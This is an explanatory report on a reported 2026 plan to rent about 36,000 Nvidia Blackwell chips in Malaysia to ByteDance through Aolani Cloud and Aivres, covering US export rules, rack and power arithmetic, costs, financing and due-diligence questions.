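# Aolani Cloud, Aivres and the supply of Nvidia Blackwell servers to ByteDance in Malaysia

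## The reported deal and who does what in it

Aolani Cloud is a young Singapore-based company that rents out computers containing AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia. On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani was working with ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, on a plan to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and the later B300, and US rules bar its sale to China. The reported plan relied on the fact that, in March 2026, those rules still allowed a Chinese company to use such chips remotely as the customer of a cloud company in a third country.

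### What the Wall Street Journal reported

Reuters summarised the Journal's account the same day, reporting that Aolani would get about 500 Blackwell computing systems, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, for Malaysia. The supplier would be Aivres, a California server maker with Chinese ownership, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went through. Tom's Hardware identified the systems as NVL72 racks in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Each rack is a cabinet sold as one unit, in which 72 Blackwell chips work as a single large computer, so 500 racks would contain 36,000 chips.

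The Journal attributed ByteDance's role, the size of the cluster and its likely cost to unnamed people familiar with the matter. It relied on company registry documents for Aolani's founding in late 2023 and its holding company in the Cayman Islands. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

An Aolani spokesperson told the Journal that the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware, 4% of the planned outlay. In a fuller Reuters story by Tanna and Christy, Aolani added that it follows all applicable export rules and aims to serve multiple companies in Asia and elsewhere. It also said that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani neither confirmed nor denied the 36,000 chips or ByteDance's part in the plan in these published replies.

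Nvidia's spokesperson defended the general practice, saying that the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" and that business from those clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. In the longer version that Tom's Hardware printed, the spokesperson argued that export controls had already given the world's second largest commercial market to foreign competitors, and that America must not repeat the mistake across Asia. The spokesperson also said that Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives products, whether directly or through a server maker.

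Tom's Hardware reported this under a headline that Nvidia "confirms no objections", and TechRepublic, in *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), repeated it as Nvidia confirming that it accepted the arrangement. But the words quoted from Nvidia are about cloud partners in general and mention neither Aolani nor ByteDance. The Tom's Hardware subheading also describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, as "on board" with the deal, but the article quotes nobody from BIS. A compliance officer should not treat the headline or the subheading as clearance.

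ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters, so its purpose is known only through the Journal, which reported that the company wants to do AI research and development outside China and meet growing demand for AI from its customers around the world. That is at least plausible, since The Decoder reports that ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Its AI apps include the chatbot Dola and the video creator Dreamina, and the Korean outlet DigitalToday noted that the company also releases overseas versions of apps it offers in China. But doing the research outside China does not settle where ByteDance may use the results, since the company can copy a trained model from one country to another.

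Tom's Hardware wrote that initial payments for the plan had reportedly been made, but did not name who paid whom. Aolani had already been leasing servers with H100 chips, from the generation before Blackwell, to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The Journal had earlier reported talks about a separate ByteDance cluster in Indonesia with more than 7,000 B200 chips. All this makes the plan look serious, but it does not show that 500 racks were in place in Malaysia in March 2026.

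Later news supports the link between the two companies. *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Aolani had been inviting banks to join a loan for chips that ByteDance would use in a Malaysian data centre. The sources were again unnamed, but this time an Aolani spokesperson responded to questions about the pause. The spokesperson said the company was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project, and did not dispute that the loan existed. It is not clear from the article whether those chips are among the 36,000.

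### The chain from chip designer to customer

Five roles matter in a deal of this kind, and each gives a company control over something different.

Nvidia designs the chips and supplies the networking equipment that connects them and the software that runs on them. In June 2026 it described this combination as the basis of its partners' AI clouds. Nvidia no longer owns the chips once it sells them, so its influence comes from deciding beforehand which cloud companies may receive the hardware. Aolani held a high grade of Nvidia partner status, Nvidia's formal recognition of a company as a cloud provider, server maker or reseller. According to Tom's Hardware, this status gives a company priority access to new chips but is not an export licence.

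Aivres is the server maker. A cloud company cannot use a B200 chip until a server maker has built it into a working machine with processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. Under the reported plan, Aivres would sell complete systems to Aolani and control them until delivery. Its records would matter to an investigator because a server maker knows which machines it built, for whom, and where it sent them.

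Aolani is the cloud owner in the deal. It is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. Aolani would own and operate the racks, sell the use of them, and decide who gets an account. A July 2026 press release, Rafay Systems' *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate on One of the Industry's First NVIDIA DSX* (2026), shows what such control can involve. Rafay's software lets a cloud company bring customers onto its machines, keep them separate, enforce policies centrally and see what is running. The release concerns GB200 NVL72 racks, the same type that Tom's Hardware named in March, so Aolani had at least some of them by the summer. It doesn't give the number of racks, their location or the names of any customers.

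How much a cloud company can see of a customer's activity depends on what it rents out. A customer may rent a managed service, in which the cloud company runs most of the software, or whole "bare metal" servers, on which the customer installs its own. With bare metal, the cloud company can see that the machines are busy and how much data goes in and out, but may have little idea what the customer is computing. The press accounts do not specify which kind of lease ByteDance was to have.

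The March accounts by Reuters, The Decoder and Tom's Hardware do not name a data-centre landlord. A landlord provides a building with electricity, cooling and security, and charges for space and power. It does not normally own the servers inside. Two later announcements show how Aolani divides the work. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) covers letters of intent under which Aolani would take up 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity across several Malaysian sites, with operations to start in the second half of 2027, and would itself provide the chips and computing infrastructure. The split is more explicit in the Philippines, where YCO Cloud (2026) contributes the digital infrastructure and local knowledge, an industrial-park developer contributes power, water and connectivity, and Aolani finances, deploys and operates more than 10,000 Blackwell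 chips.

The landlord can help confirm that servers are where they should be, because it controls access to the building and meters the electricity.

ByteDance is the customer. It would pay to use the cluster and decide which models to train on it, with what data and for which products. According to Aolani's account of its contracts, ByteDance would own none of the hardware, so someone who judged the deal only by the owner named on the invoice would miss the company for which the cluster is being built.

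### Why ByteDance could rent what it could not buy

Export controls developed around the movement of goods. Whether an American exporter needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip abroad depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. In early 2026, the US did not allow Blackwell chips to be exported to China. Washington had been loosening the rules for an older chip, the H200, and Tanna and Christy cite an earlier Reuters report that the US was willing to let ByteDance buy it, although Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions. According to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips to use outside of China*, those conditions included a know-your-customer requirement meant to keep the chips from China's military. The looser rules did not cover Blackwell. According to The Decoder, the US government had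 even blocked the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, in November 2025.

ByteDance could not easily solve the problem by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips, because some export rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters. A ByteDance office in Singapore, for example, still has a Chinese parent. The strictest chip rules apply to Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

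Because ByteDance would rent the chips rather than buy them, Aolani would be the buyer and Malaysia the destination. Tom's Hardware noted that shipments of such chips to Malaysia typically needed no BIS licence at the time, though the seller still had to carry out compliance checks. ByteDance would have remote access, meaning it would use the chips over a network without taking possession of them. The rules at the time mainly governed where the hardware went, and much less who logged in to it. BIS changed that with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026.

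ByteDance was also not on the Entity List, the BIS list of companies to which nobody may export controlled US technology without a licence. Having ByteDance as a customer therefore did not by itself stop the sale to Aolani. A company that is not on the list can still be unable to buy a Blackwell chip for a data centre in Beijing, because the restriction on China covers the whole country.

American concern about such arrangements predates this plan. The Decoder compares it with the case of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, the US government made G42 give up its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips. The fear then was that Chinese companies would use restricted hardware through third parties, even if it never entered China.

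Diversion, a different problem, is the movement of controlled hardware to a country or user other than the one declared to the exporter or the authorities, as when an exporter declares a rack for Malaysia and a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled to China from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) described Blackwell chips that two Chinese firms had installed in a Shanghai data centre with links to the founder of Megaspeed, a neocloud that had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security counts Malaysia among the countries with a higher-than-normal risk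 of diversion.

The Journal's account contains no evidence of diversion by Aolani, Aivres or ByteDance. Under the reported plan, the chips would stay in Malaysia. Diversion and remote use require different checks. An inspector can count the racks in a building to find out whether any are missing, but can't tell from that count who is using the rest from another country.

### Where the press accounts disagree

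Retellings of the Journal's story differ on what Aolani is buying and from whom. Engadget says it is buying components from Nvidia, while Reuters, DigitalToday and Tom's Hardware say it is buying servers from Aivres. The Aivres version is better supported because Reuters and Tom's Hardware attribute the company's role directly to the Journal. Nvidia's phrase about partners receiving products "directly or through an OEM" (an original equipment manufacturer, here a server maker) is consistent with either route. The difference matters to a lender or an official because anyone who accepted Engadget's version would leave Aivres out of their background checks.

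Engadget also reports that ByteDance plans to invest the $2.5 billion, and names ByteDance as the buyer of the chips in its headline. Reuters gives that sum only as the likely cost of the hardware, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the expansion. A customer's prepayments or long lease can help a neocloud borrow, so ByteDance may well be helping to finance the purchase in some way, but that would not make it the owner.

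Sources disagree about Aolani's nationality. TechRepublic calls it a Malaysian cloud operator, Engadget and The Business Times place it in Singapore, and Reuters calls it "Southeast Asian". Aolani (2026) says in a press release that it was founded in 2023 and has its headquarters in Singapore. "Malaysian" probably confuses the company with the location of its servers. There is also a Cayman Islands holding company, so Aolani's headquarters, place of registration and servers may be in three different places. For export control, it matters more who ultimately owns and directs Aolani, which none of these descriptions establishes.

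### The questions a judge of the deal must answer

The order below runs from the hardware, through the companies and the law, to the means of checking.

1. What do 500 Blackwell systems contain, what do they cost, and how much power and cooling do they need?
2. Who owns Aolani, and how could a company with $100 million of hardware pay for $2.5 billion more?
3. Who owns Aivres, and what is its record as a supplier?
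4. How do Nvidia's chips reach a cloud company, and what does Nvidia check before they do?
5. Was the plan lawful under the rules of March 2026?
6. What does the BIS rule of November 2026 require of the cluster now?
7. How can an outsider establish where the servers are and who is using them?
8. Which of the reported facts does the evidence support, and which remain unknown?

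## What 500 Blackwell systems contain, cost and need

An outsider can check a report like the Journal's without visiting the site, because a cluster's chip count, rack count, price and electricity use depend on one another. A wrong figure for one is usually inconsistent with the others. The Journal's figures, as Reuters reported them, are about 500 systems, roughly 36,000 B200 chips and more than $2.5 billion.

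### Inside a GB200 NVL72 rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack fits those numbers. It is built from circuit boards that each hold one Grace processor and two B200 chips, a combination Nvidia calls a GB200 "superchip". Grace is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software and supplies the B200s with data, while the B200s do most of the AI arithmetic. Two boards fit in a compute tray, a flat computer that slides into the rack like a drawer. Supermicro, another server maker, specifies 18 compute trays per rack, which gives 36 Grace processors and 72 B200s.

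Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips. The switches let each B200 exchange data with any other in the rack at 1.8 terabytes a second. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, counted 5,184 copper cables behind the trays and put such connections at 8 to 10 times the speed of the network between racks. The speed matters because developers split a large model across many chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. Chips in different racks communicate over an InfiniBand or Ethernet network, which adds to the cost of the cluster.

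So many chips in one cabinet produce more heat than air can carry away. Air-cooled racks of the older H100 typically stop at about 40 kilowatts, according to Patel and colleagues, and a GB200 NVL72 needs about three times that. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips therefore carries most of the heat out of the rack, and air removes the rest. HPE, which also sells the rack, says it consumes 132 kilowatts, of which liquid removes 115 and air 17. A building designed for ordinary servers would need new plumbing or extra equipment to pass the heat from the liquid to the air. Malaysia already had a suitable site before the Journal's story. w.media's *YTL Power completes Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025) reported liquid-cooled GB200 racks operating there by early November 2025.

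### Why 36,000 chips means 500 racks

Five hundred systems contain exactly 36,000 chips only if each has 72. The more traditional Nvidia server has eight chips, so 500 of them would contain 4,000, and 36,000 chips would fill 4,500 servers.

The rack model is an inference from this arithmetic. Reuters refers only to "Blackwell computing systems", and Tom's Hardware, which names the GB200 NVL72, does not give a source for the model. The inference is good, but the match between the two numbers does not confirm the size of the order, because both are rounded and someone may have calculated one from the other.

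Dividing by 72 also doesn't rule out the GB300 NVL72, a later rack with 72 of the newer B300 chips. Ruling it out depends on the chip's name, which Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) gives as B300 in the line under the headline but B200 in the text. The text is more reliable because it cites the Journal for the name. Aolani's July 2026 announcement with Rafay also gives some support to the B200, since it concerned GB200 racks.

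Nvidia's naming adds to the confusion, because "GB200" can mean either the superchip, which contains two B200s, or the rack, which contains 36 superchips. The same hardware can appear as 36,000 B200s, 18,000 GB200 superchips or 500 GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, notes that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. A reader who took "36,000 GB200s" to mean superchips would expect 72,000 chips in 1,000 racks and double their estimates of cost and power.

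### What the $2.5 billion probably covers

The reported cost comes to $5 million a rack, or about $69,000 a chip. Nvidia does not confirm list prices for these racks, so this cost can only be compared with estimates and quotes. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) estimated in August 2025 what a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company, would pay. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives price ranges from one unnamed source. Nvidia (2026) mentions a $5 million hardware investment in marketing material about the revenue from a rack, but does not list what it covers.

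| Basis | Per rack | 500 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan | $5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Patel and Nishball, GB200 rack alone | $3.1 million | $1.55 billion |
| Patel and Nishball, with networking, storage and other items | $3.9 million | $1.95 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, GB200 rack | $2.8–3.4 million | $1.4–1.7 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, GB300 rack | $6–6.5 million | $3–3.25 billion |
| Nvidia, GB200 investment | $5 million | $2.5 billion |

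At these prices, 500 GB200 racks alone would cost at least $800 million less than the reported sum. The $2.5 billion therefore probably includes networking and storage, but even that leaves about $550 million unexplained. A small company like Aolani may pay more than a hyperscaler. Support could also explain some of the gap, since the Tom's Hardware source warned that many quotes come without a proper warranty. Or the racks could be GB300s, which would cost $3 billion or more and so also fit the reported "more than $2.5 billion". The price is believable for either model, so a lender can't use it to determine which one Aolani ordered.

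As a hardware cost, the sum should leave out the building, the land, the electrical substation and the electricity itself.

### How much power the cluster needs

Five hundred racks would draw 66 megawatts at HPE's figure of 132 kilowatts a rack, and 62.5 to 67.5 megawatts at Supermicro's range of 125 to 135 kilowatts. The total therefore depends little on the choice of server maker.

Epoch AI multiplies the power of the AI servers by 1.14 to cover networking, storage and other computing equipment. This brings the cluster's "IT power", the power for all its computing hardware, to about 75 megawatts. To cover cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 at a hyperscaler's site and by 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. This gives 90 to 105 megawatts for the whole facility, and the upper end is the safer assumption for a neocloud in rented space. That is roughly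 a fifth of the 500 megawatts for which Aolani later signed letters of intent in Malaysia.

This is the capacity the site must have available. Actual consumption is lower because chips sit idle and machines go out of service. Epoch AI estimates that average use is 60% to 80% of capacity, so a site with a 105-megawatt connection should draw an average of 63 to 84 megawatts once the cluster is in full use.

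Electricity would cost far less than the chips. The site would use about 645 gigawatt-hours a year at 70% of capacity, which would cost about $54 million at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, the US industrial price in Epoch AI's cost model. A Malaysian tariff will differ, but even at twice that price, a year's electricity would cost less than 5% of what the hardware reportedly cost.

The IT power also gives another way to check the price. Epoch AI estimates $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. For 75 megawatts, that comes to a little under $2 billion of equipment and about $900 million of construction. The equipment figure almost matches Patel and Nishball's all-in price, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI's cost model uses public estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published theirs. The construction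 figure is more useful because it roughly measures what a landlord would have to spend before Aolani could switch the racks on. The $2.5 billion probably doesn't include that spending.

### How much training it could do

Nvidia lists a peak of 720 petaflops for one GB200 NVL72 rack using 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), the format that Epoch AI believes most leading developers use for training. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia's figures normally assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Training rarely benefits from sparsity, so the usable peak is half that, 360 petaflops a rack or 5 petaflops a chip.

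The combined peak of 36,000 chips is 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100's peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ on the same basis, so the cluster would match the peak of about 91,000 H100s.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. Patel and Nishball measured about 43% of peak in FP8 when training Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, on up to 2,304 H100s. If the Malaysian cluster reached 40%, a 90-day run on all its chips would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30%, it would perform 4.2 × 10²⁶. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. At 40% of peak, the cluster could repeat that run in about six days.

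The 40% is an assumption carried over from the H100. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the copper NVLink connections kept failing. They expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year. ByteDance would also do less training if it used some of the chips to run its apps for customers.

This is a mid-sized cluster by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, nearly 14 times as much as the Malaysian plan. Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. Abilene's computing power reached about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, or 11 times that of the Malaysian plan.

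In August 2024, however, the cluster would have been the largest site Epoch AI tracked, ahead of one with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. It would have about 70% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in January 2026, which is a fairer comparison for a Chinese company. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, so the country can host a cluster of this size. Epoch AI lists the owner of the campus's chips as unknown, which is not evidence that Aolani owns them.

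### Signs that a reported figure is wrong

Simple division reveals some errors. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports a plan for about 500 Blackwell "GPUs" (the chips themselves), then describes them as 36,000 B200s. At the reported total, 500 chips would cost $5 million each, which is the price of a whole rack. If a chip count is not close to a multiple of 72, the order may mix racks with eight-chip servers, or the reporter may have confused chips with superchips.

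The number of cabinets may not match the number of systems. Nvidia also designed a version of the GB200 system that spreads the 72 chips over two adjacent cabinets, for buildings that cannot power or cool 120 kilowatts in one cabinet, and 500 of those systems would fill 1,000 cabinets. Some other cabinets contain no B200s. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* specifies 10 management racks for every 16 compute racks, which would add more than 300 to a cluster of this size. An inspector would do better to count compute trays, because either version should have 9,000 of them, with four B200s each.

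A price well below $2.8 million for a GB200 rack suggests an incomplete system or a quote that excludes support. If the price is well above $6.5 million, the contract probably includes something else, such as extra storage, financing or part of the building. A price between those limits does little to identify the model, since Tom's Hardware's source put even the next-generation Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 chips, at $5 million to $7 million.

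Claims about computing power are the easiest to inflate. Nvidia's highest figure for the rack is 1,440 petaflops, for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. A seller could therefore truthfully advertise 500 racks as 720 exaflops (720,000 petaflops), four times the 180 exaflops available for FP8 training. Such figures can be compared only when the number format and use of sparsity are known.

Power is the hardest thing to fake, because a site can't run more racks than its connection can supply. With Epoch AI's multipliers, each rack needs about 210 kilowatts of supply at an ordinary rented site, or 180 at a very efficient one. A building with a 50-megawatt connection could therefore run about 240 to 280 racks. If a company claims to have 500 there, some are switched off, are at another site or don't exist.

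w.media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor* reports that the national utility has initially allocated the site 145 megawatts, with power available in September 2026 at the earliest. The ByteDance cluster would use more than two thirds of that allocation, and it could not have run on that supply in March. GB200 and GB300 racks cannot be told apart by their power use, because HPE rates the GB300 version at 132 to 140 kilowatts, almost the same as the GB200.

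## Aolani Cloud and how it could pay for the project

Aolani is a private company and has not published its accounts. Public information about it comes from the Journal's story, Aolani's press releases and a few profiles of the people behind it. That is little information for anyone who has to approve or finance $2.5 billion of hardware.

### Who founded, owns and runs it

According to The Decoder, Aolani's founding investors included K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm. The names of the others are not public.

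K3, a founding investor in Aolani, has also invested in ByteDance, Aolani's best-known customer. K3's founder, Kuok Meng Xiong, has held a seat on a ByteDance board. He is also on the board of the Indian motorcycle maker TVS Motor, whose profile of him, *Kuok Meng Xiong*, lists ByteDance among K3's 70 investments and Kuok as a director of ByteDance (Singapore). A conference biography, DealStreetAsia's *Kuok Meng Xiong*, also puts him on the board of "ByteDance SEA".

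K3 owns part of both Aolani and ByteDance, but the size of each stake is not public. This does not make Aolani a ByteDance subsidiary, but a lender should ask whether Aolani and ByteDance negotiated their contract at arm's length, and an export-control officer should ask whether ByteDance can appoint Aolani's directors or take over its chips. Both profiles are undated, so Kuok may no longer have the seat.

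According to the DealStreetAsia biography, he also sits on the boards of Kuok Singapore and Kuok Brothers, two companies in the Kuok family's business group. The group could afford to put a large sum into Aolani, but no published account reports that it has.

Aolani's chief executive is Nicholas Chia. According to Singapore Technology Week's *Nicholas Chia*, he began his career at Citi, held senior posts at Standard Chartered, OCBC and CLSA, and then led data-centre investments and developments at firms including Verdnex Data Centers and Racks Central. His duties at Aolani include "institutional fundraising". His background suits a company whose hardest task is raising money. The profile does not mention any experience running large AI clusters.

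The press accounts and Aolani's announcements do not identify the company's directors, other shareholders or auditor. The Journal cited company registry documents, but the outlets that retold its story did not reproduce them. The registries of Singapore and Malaysia sell extracts that list a local company's directors, shareholders and any charges, which are lenders' claims on its assets. Ordering one requires the company's exact legal name, and Aolani's September announcements use only the trading name. Even with the legal name, an extract for a Singapore subsidiary might show only the Cayman Islands holding company as its owner. The Cayman registrar does not disclose shareholders to the public, so a lender would have to get the rest from Aolani.

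Aolani's Malaysian landlords are also unnamed. One possible lead is Racks Central, Chia's former employer, which is building a 510-megawatt campus in Johor. Its chief executive told Yong (2026), in *Johor set to host Southeast Asia's first AI factory campus*, that the company aimed to deliver a first large Blackwell cluster by the end of 2026 to "the customer", whom he did not name. Aolani already had some GB200 racks in July, before that campus was due to open, so at least those racks must be elsewhere. Chia's old job is a reason to ask Racks Central who its tenant is, but it is not evidence that the tenant is Aolani.

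Aolani says it has been an Nvidia Cloud Partner since 2023. Its investors only founded it late that year, so it would have had to win Nvidia's recognition within weeks. That is possible, as Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the neocloud later linked to Blackwell chips in Shanghai, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023. The early date is therefore weak evidence that Aolani had run anything by then. Its first reported deployment for ByteDance, with H100s, came more than a year later.

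### How a small company can borrow billions

A neocloud can buy $2.5 billion of chips without having that much money itself, but it needs a customer whose promise to pay is good enough to borrow against. Margulies (2026), in *Asia's AI hardware bet has a financing problem*, argued that Asia can build the data centres but that paying for the chips inside them is harder. Neoclouds usually combine several sources of money.

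**The customer contract** comes first because the rest of the financing depends on it. The customer agrees to rent the whole cluster for several years and to pay whether or not it uses the chips. A lender then cares less about Aolani's $100 million of hardware than about ByteDance's ability to pay. The lender also cares which ByteDance company signs, because a small foreign subsidiary's promise is worth much less without a guarantee from the parent.

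**Customer prepayment** reduces the amount to borrow. Bitdeer AI, for example, has sold all the capacity of a 9.5-megawatt Malaysian site for GB300 racks before switching it on. According to The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer AI Secures $800 Million in Offtake Commitments for Malaysia Data Center*, the five-year contracts should bring in more than $800 million, and Bitdeer intends prepayments to cover over half of the capital cost. The initial payments that Tom's Hardware reported for the Blackwell plan could equally have been prepayments by ByteDance or Aolani's deposits with Aivres.

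**Loans** usually cover most of the rest. The neocloud sets up a separate company that owns the chips and holds the customer contract, and lenders take a claim on both. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, did this in August 2026 with a $2.6 billion loan, about the size of the whole Malaysian plan. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes it as a delayed-draw loan, meaning CoreWeave takes the money in stages.

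CoreWeave is much bigger than Aolani, so Zankore is a better comparison. *Zankore lands $3.1bn syndicated loan for AI infrastructure buildout* (Tjaardstra, 2026) describes it as a new firm. Five banks (Citi, ING, Natixis, UOB and QNB) lent it the $3.1bn to build an Nvidia cloud in Indonesia. Private credit funds, which accept more risk, used to dominate such lending in Asia. A Chinese report on the banks' entry, 金融界's *银行进入亚洲GPU融资领域，已在约38亿美元贷款中发挥关键作用* (2026), adds that JPMorgan, Barclays, Deutsche Bank, Santander and Sumitomo Mitsui have also been assessing loans linked to chips, and that some American banks bring in experts from head office to value the hardware. A young company in Southeast Asia could therefore borrow on the scale of the ByteDance plan by the autumn of 2026. It was probably harder in March, when fewer banks were in the market.

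**Supplier credit** can fill a funding gap. A server maker may deliver racks and wait some months for payment, or a chip designer may promise to repay part of a loan if the neocloud can't. There is no public evidence that Aivres gave Aolani such terms, but Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to what Aolani called a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". Aolani said the agreement would "unlock financing", but the two companies have not published the terms. Nvidia probably guarantees some of Aolani's obligations and receives part of the rent in return. If so, Nvidia has a financial interest in a company that its own staff must clear for compliance.

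**The landlord** borrows to pay for the building and recovers the cost through rent. w.media's *MRCB enters data center market with 65 MW project in Bukit Jalil* (2026) reports that a 65-megawatt data centre planned in Kuala Lumpur will cost about $507 million and that its operator has agreed to a ten-year lease. That works out at $7.8 million a megawatt. At that rate, a building for the ByteDance cluster's 75 megawatts of IT power, or up to 105 megawatts with cooling, would cost about $600 million to $800 million, a little less than the $900 million that Epoch AI's construction cost implies. Malaysian landlords can borrow this much. Cheng's *DayOne secures $3.67bn financing to support Malaysia's AI buildout* (2026) reports that DayOne, which operates the large Johor campus that Epoch AI tracks, borrowed $3.67 billion from seven banks. But a ten-year lease commits the cloud company for much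 longer than a typical customer contract lasts.

### A worked repayment example

The example below shows how Aolani could pay for the project. The hardware cost and the number of chips come from the reported plan. Everything else is an assumption, and Aolani's real terms may be quite different.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips |
| Customer contract | Five years, all chips, payable whether used or not |
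| Prepayment | 20% ($500 million), deducted from the rent in equal parts over five years |
| Owners' money | 10% ($250 million) |
| Loan | 70% ($1.75 billion) over five years at 10% interest, in equal monthly payments |
| Running costs | $250 million a year for the building, electricity, repairs, insurance and staff |
| Lenders' safety margin | Income after running costs must be 1.3 times the loan payments |

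The loan payments come to $37.2 million a month, or $446 million a year. With the safety margin, Aolani must have $580 million a year left after running costs, so the customer must pay $830 million a year in cash. The prepayment covers another $100 million of each year's rent, which brings the full rent to $930 million a year, or $4.65 billion over the contract.

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 36,000 chips provide about 315 million chip-hours, and the rent is about $2.95 per chip-hour. This doesn't look high, since Bitdeer's contracts should bring in about $17 million a year for each megawatt, compared with $12 million per megawatt of IT power in the example, although Bitdeer's customers will get the newer B300.

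If nothing goes wrong, the owners keep about $134 million a year before tax on an investment of $250 million, and they own the chips at the end. But $250 million is two and a half times the value of all the hardware Aolani had in March, so even on these terms the company would have needed new investors. If the customer made a larger prepayment, covering half the hardware cost as in Bitdeer's plan, the loan would shrink to $1 billion and the yearly payments to $255 million.

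### What fails if the customer, the chips or the licence fails

Suppose the customer in the example stops paying after two years. Aolani would still owe about $1.15 billion, 46% of what the hardware cost, and would have to keep paying the landlord. Just to cover its running costs and loan payments, it would have to rent every chip to other customers at $2.21 an hour, or three quarters of them at the old price. Finding new customers for 500 racks at once would be hard, particularly since a customer like ByteDance would be most likely to leave when demand for chips had fallen everywhere. Unless the contract says otherwise, the departing customer might also ask Aolani to return the unused $300 million of its prepayment.

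A fall in the chips' value does no immediate harm while the customer keeps paying, but it matters if the contract ends before the loan does. Global Data Center Hub found this mismatch at CoreWeave, whose new loan lasts about five years while the customer contracts backing it average about three. With a three-year contract, the borrower in the example would still owe $806 million when the rent stopped. The lenders would then depend on what three-year-old Blackwell chips could earn in competition with two newer generations.

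The consequences of a refused licence depend on the timing. Before delivery, the banks can withhold the loan, as they did in November 2026 when they paused the $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would use. Aolani might lose its deposits and have to return the customer's prepayment. If a government bars the customer after the racks are running, the rent stops even though the customer is willing and able to pay. The chips also become harder to sell, because the same rules limit who may buy them and where they may go. One decision in Washington can therefore damage both the contract and the chips, so a lender is wrong to count them as separate protections.

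Suspicion can be enough to end a data centre lease. The Malaysian developer Exsim and its cloud tenant Aperia ended their contract by mutual agreement in March 2025, after Singapore began investigating where servers shipped through the region had ended up, according to EdgeProp's *Exsim cancels Aperia data centre contract*. Exsim then turned to an unnamed Japanese company. A neocloud that loses its lease can't earn anything from its racks until it finds another building with enough power and cooling.

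### ByteDance's contract with Nscale

ByteDance has already rented Blackwell chips in this way from Nscale, a British neocloud. Nscale's case is better documented because the company filed papers to sell shares in the United States. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, rented the chips in a Norwegian data centre and supplied 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. The filings did not name ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

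A compliance officer who searched those papers for "ByteDance" would have found nothing. The same could happen with Aolani, whose contract may be with Spring or another subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Anyone checking Aolani should ask for the customer's full legal name and ultimate parent, and a lender should also ask whether the parent has guaranteed the rent.

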